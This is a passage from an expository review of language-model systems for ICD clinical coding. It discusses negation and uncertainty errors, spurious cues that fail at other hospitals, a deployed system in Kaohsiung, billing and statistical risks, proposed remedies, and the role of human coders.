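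e^(−0.556) = 0.57.

The model seems to have trouble with full sentences rather than with "no" or "possible" in particular. Much of that trouble was in identifying where a passage begins and ends. When partial overlap counted as a match, the 34-point gap between 58% and 24% shrank to 12 points. The test also doesn't show whether the model understood negation, because the model could find the words "no pneumonia" without recognising that the patient didn't have pneumonia.

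In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) also tested tasks other than coding, in this case summarising and rewriting. They used fixed rules to find 9,184 statements in 1,200 clinical documents and sort them into five levels of certainty, from clearly absent to under investigation. Three language models from 2025 then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve uncertainty didn't fully solve the problem. Reviewers judged 82% of a sample of the extracted statements correct, so some of the apparent distortions may be errors in the benchmark, but probably not most.

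The effect of such a change on coding would depend on whether the rule for inpatient or clinic records applies. If a model rewrites "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia" in the final diagnosis of a hospital stay, the code stays the same. In a clinic note, the change would give the patient a code for a disease that nobody has confirmed. The models also had trouble telling neighbouring levels of certainty apart, but inpatient coders don't need to distinguish "probable" from "possible". The greater danger would arise if a hospital used one model to draft summaries and another to code them, because a coder who checked the codes against the draft would see a diagnosis stated as certain and have no reason to question it.

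### What changes at another hospital

Researchers train and test most coding models on records from the same hospital, so published scores are a poor guide to how the models would do elsewhere. Spurious cues are likely to fail at a new hospital because they depend on the mix of patients.

Suppose a model learns to assign an HIV code to anyone who takes antiretroviral drugs. At a hospital where 95 of every 100 patients on these drugs have HIV, 95% of the HIV codes it assigns are correct. At a clinic that prescribes the drugs mainly for prevention, perhaps only 5% are. A doctor's statement that the patient is HIV positive justifies the code in both places.

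A model could also learn traces of who wrote the note. If the heart failure ward uses its own template, the template's headings predict heart failure codes. Relying on these headings would raise the model's score at that hospital, where the test summaries come from the same wards, but would be useless or misleading elsewhere. It is unclear how much coding models rely on such traces.

Classifiers for other kinds of text can fail badly when they rely on a spurious cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another. BERT had learned to treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign of implication. It scored about 84% on ordinary test data but only 52% on HANS, a test set designed to make shared words a poor guide, where guessing would give about 50%. A coding model would probably lose less accuracy at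 a new hospital, because the records there would be different but not designed to mislead it.

Cues that are valid in the training data can also fail elsewhere. In MIMIC's discharge summaries, "possible pneumonia" in the final diagnosis correctly leads to a pneumonia code. In an outpatient clinic, a model that had learned this would wrongly code suspected diseases as confirmed ones. A classifier trained only on MIMIC-IV also couldn't assign the code for COVID-19, because the records end in about 2019. Abbreviations and section headings also vary between hospitals.

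A model may score lower at a second hospital because the coders there assign codes differently, so a lower score wouldn't prove that the model relied on spurious cues. Professional coders who recoded MIMIC-III charts reproduced fewer than half of the original codes. In a fair transfer test, the same coders would code records from both hospitals. Researchers could then compare records that state the diagnosis with records that mention only an associated drug. If the model relied on the drug, its errors at the second hospital should increase mainly in the drug-only records.

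### A coding system in use in Kaohsiung

In *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a coding system they built into the daily work of a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. They trained two models on about 129,000 of the hospital's discharge summaries from 2019 and 2020. One was a hierarchical attention network (HAN), which builds a vector for each sentence and then one for the whole document. The other was GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to write out the codes. Coders saw a checklist of suggested codes with confidence scores, could highlight the words with the most attention, and chose the final codes themselves.

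The table combines the paper's monthly figures for 2,632 hospital stays between February and April 2023. The principal diagnosis is the main reason for the stay.

| Result | HAN | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All codes correct | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Principal diagnosis correct, but errors in other codes | 49.7% | 59.5% |
| Principal diagnosis wrong | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| All codes wrong | 5.5% | 3.6% |

GPT-2 got the principal diagnosis right in 76% of stays, ten points more than HAN, but it was no better at getting every code right. Both models did much better on this strict measure than the models Gan and colleagues examined on MIMIC, which never exceeded 1.1%. One reason is that the Kaohsiung training summaries average only 4.4 codes, compared with about 16 in MIMIC. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each code right would get all the codes right in 0.8⁴ = 41% of stays with four codes,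 but only 0.8¹⁶ = 3% of stays with sixteen.

GPT-2 could read only 1,024 word pieces of each summary. The sample summary in the paper lists the discharge diagnoses near the top in short, plain phrases. If most summaries follow this layout, the limit would remove little of the most useful text.

It isn't clear whether performance fell after deployment. The abstract compares GPT-2's F1 of 0.621 on the new stays with 0.667 on an earlier test set. But according to the results section, 0.621 is the score for the principal code alone. The corresponding score on the earlier test set was 0.575, so performance may have improved.

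The evaluation may also overstate how well the system would perform across the hospital's full workload. Dai and colleagues started with 15,756 stays and excluded 48% that were outside the payment scheme and 35% that had incomplete records. A senior coder, who was also a co-author, judged the principal diagnoses while seeing the models' suggestions, and may have accepted some diagnoses that a coder working without them wouldn't have chosen. The study shows that the models remained useful at the same hospital two years after their training data ended, but it didn't test them at another hospital.

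### Bills, disease statistics and audits

The principal diagnosis largely determines how much a hospital is paid, so a wrong one can be expensive. In Kaohsiung, GPT-2's agreement with the coder on broad payment categories averaged 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement between the coder and GPT-2 was at chance level for the payment category for multiple severe injuries, which requires injuries to more than one part of the body. The coder put four stays in this category and GPT-2 put three others. The principal diagnosis matched in six of these seven stays, but the secondary codes differed. For example, GPT-2 added a bruised lung and missed a spinal cord injury. A few wrong secondary codes were enough to change the payment category.

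Gan and colleagues cite an estimate that coding errors, together with efforts to improve coding, cost the United States $25 billion a year. They also warn that authorities may treat some errors as fraud. A model adds to this risk because it can repeat the same mistake across thousands of bills.

Repeated mistakes can also distort disease statistics while hardly affecting F1. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 hospital patients have a pulmonary embolism, and doctors rule one out in another 5,000. A model that finds all the real cases but also assigns the code to 10% of the ruled-out cases will count 1,500 embolisms, 50% too many. With 16 codes per patient, those 500 errors are 0.03% of all codes. If doctors then order more scans and rule out an embolism in 10,000 patients, the count will rise to 2,000, even though the disease is no more common.

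Models could also help with auditing. Gan and colleagues suggest running a model after a coder has finished, to flag codes that it predicts with high confidence but the coder left out. This doesn't interrupt the coder's work, and it could catch simple oversights. But a model trained on the hospital's past codes will have learned some of the hospital's mistakes, so it is unlikely to flag them. The check is even weaker if the same model suggested codes to the coder earlier.

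### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to delete negated and hypothetical statements before coding. Douglas and colleagues did this, and micro F1 hardly changed. Such a filter leaves misleading drug names in the text. It also has to follow the coding rules. Removing every "possible" diagnosis would delete conditions that inpatient coders must record. Even a ruled-out disease can matter, because a patient who was exposed to COVID-19 but turned out not to have it gets a code for the exposure.

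Another approach is to train models on the evidence that people mark. Metzner, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (2025), using models that identify where a cancer started from pathology reports rather than assign codes to discharge summaries. Specialists had marked passages averaging about 14 words, or 4% of a report. The researchers added these passages to the training data as separate examples and compared the result with adding the same number of complete reports. The table gives scores out of 100 for an ordinary Longformer and for one with an extra attention layer for phrases.

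| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary | Macro F1, ordinary | Accuracy, extra layer | Macro F1, extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| The same, plus 96,679 marked passages | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
| The same, plus 96,679 more reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |

The marked passages helped a little, but adding training reports helped more. Extra reports are also cheaper for ICD coding, because hospitals already code stays for billing, whereas somebody would have to mark the evidence. However, the test reports came from the same cancer registries as the training reports, so spurious cues would have worked as well in testing as in training. If marked evidence makes models rely less on such cues, the benefit might appear only in tests on another institution's reports.

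Ravuru and Srivastava try to find spurious cues with a method called UNMASK. A language model suggests patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes a small program to check text for each one. The researchers keep only the patterns that statistical tests link to a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

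On natural language inference, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. Neither relied on the tenth, even though it was strongly associated with its label in the data, so a correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its score on HANS from 52 to 65, while its score on ordinary test data changed by at most 1.2 points.

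The method found no spurious cues in classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test, and removing them hardly changed the predictions. Words of praise are valid evidence in this task, as "atrial fibrillation" is in coding. If an edit removes one such word but keeps the review positive, the classifier can still use other evidence in the review.

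Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test UNMASK on clinical notes. It might detect the levothyroxine shortcut, because a program can easily check whether a summary contains the drug but not the diagnosis. But most ICD codes are too rare for its statistical tests, and the method can't find cues that don't fit a simple rule, such as a hospital's writing style.

### With and without a coder

A phrase detector that shows its evidence may be good enough to assist a coder. A doctor's statement usually justifies a code, so a detector that finds these statements quickly is useful even if it misses some context. A coder who sees "pneumonia" highlighted in "pneumonia ruled out" can reject the suggestion at once. The software needs to show the whole sentence, the section and the date, because the coder can't apply the rules about heart attacks or suspected diseases from the highlighted word alone.

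This only works if coders check the suggestions. Gan and colleagues name over-trust as a risk and recommend studying coders as they use these systems. In Kaohsiung, about 66% of the codes that GPT-2 suggested on the earlier test set were correct, so about 34 of every 100 suggestions were wrong. If coders kept all the correct codes and rejected 80% of the wrong ones, about 9% of the codes they accepted would be wrong. If they rejected only half of the wrong ones, about 20% would be. GPT-2 also missed a third of the correct codes, and highlighting can't help coders notice codes that it didn't suggest.

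The case against using these models without a coder is much stronger. Gan and colleagues cite two British studies in which human coders got every code right in 54% and 67.5% of cases, far above the 16.5% in Kaohsiung or the 1.1% on MIMIC. They also compare accuracy on individual codes, measured by dividing the number of codes two lists share by the number that appear in either. PLM-ICD scored 42% to 47%, while the median for human coders in a review of 32 British studies was 83%. The comparison is rough, because the human studies used different records and definitions of accuracy, and errors in MIMIC's reference codes lower the model's score.

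The CMS and NCHS rules also sometimes require coders to ask the doctor a question, which a standard classifier can't do because it can only assign a code or leave it out. For example, "urosepsis" looks like a clear cue for sepsis, but the rules don't treat the two terms as synonyms and give "urosepsis" no default code, so the coder has to ask what the doctor meant.

Gan and colleagues suggest automating only the simpler cases and leaving the rest to people. Simple cases would be hard to find in MIMIC-IV, where only about 1% of stays have a single three-character ICD-10 code and more than half have at least six. Outpatient visits are often simpler and may be a better place to start. But outpatient coders, unlike inpatient coders, don't code suspected diseases as if they were confirmed, so a model trained on hospital stays would first have to learn not to code them.
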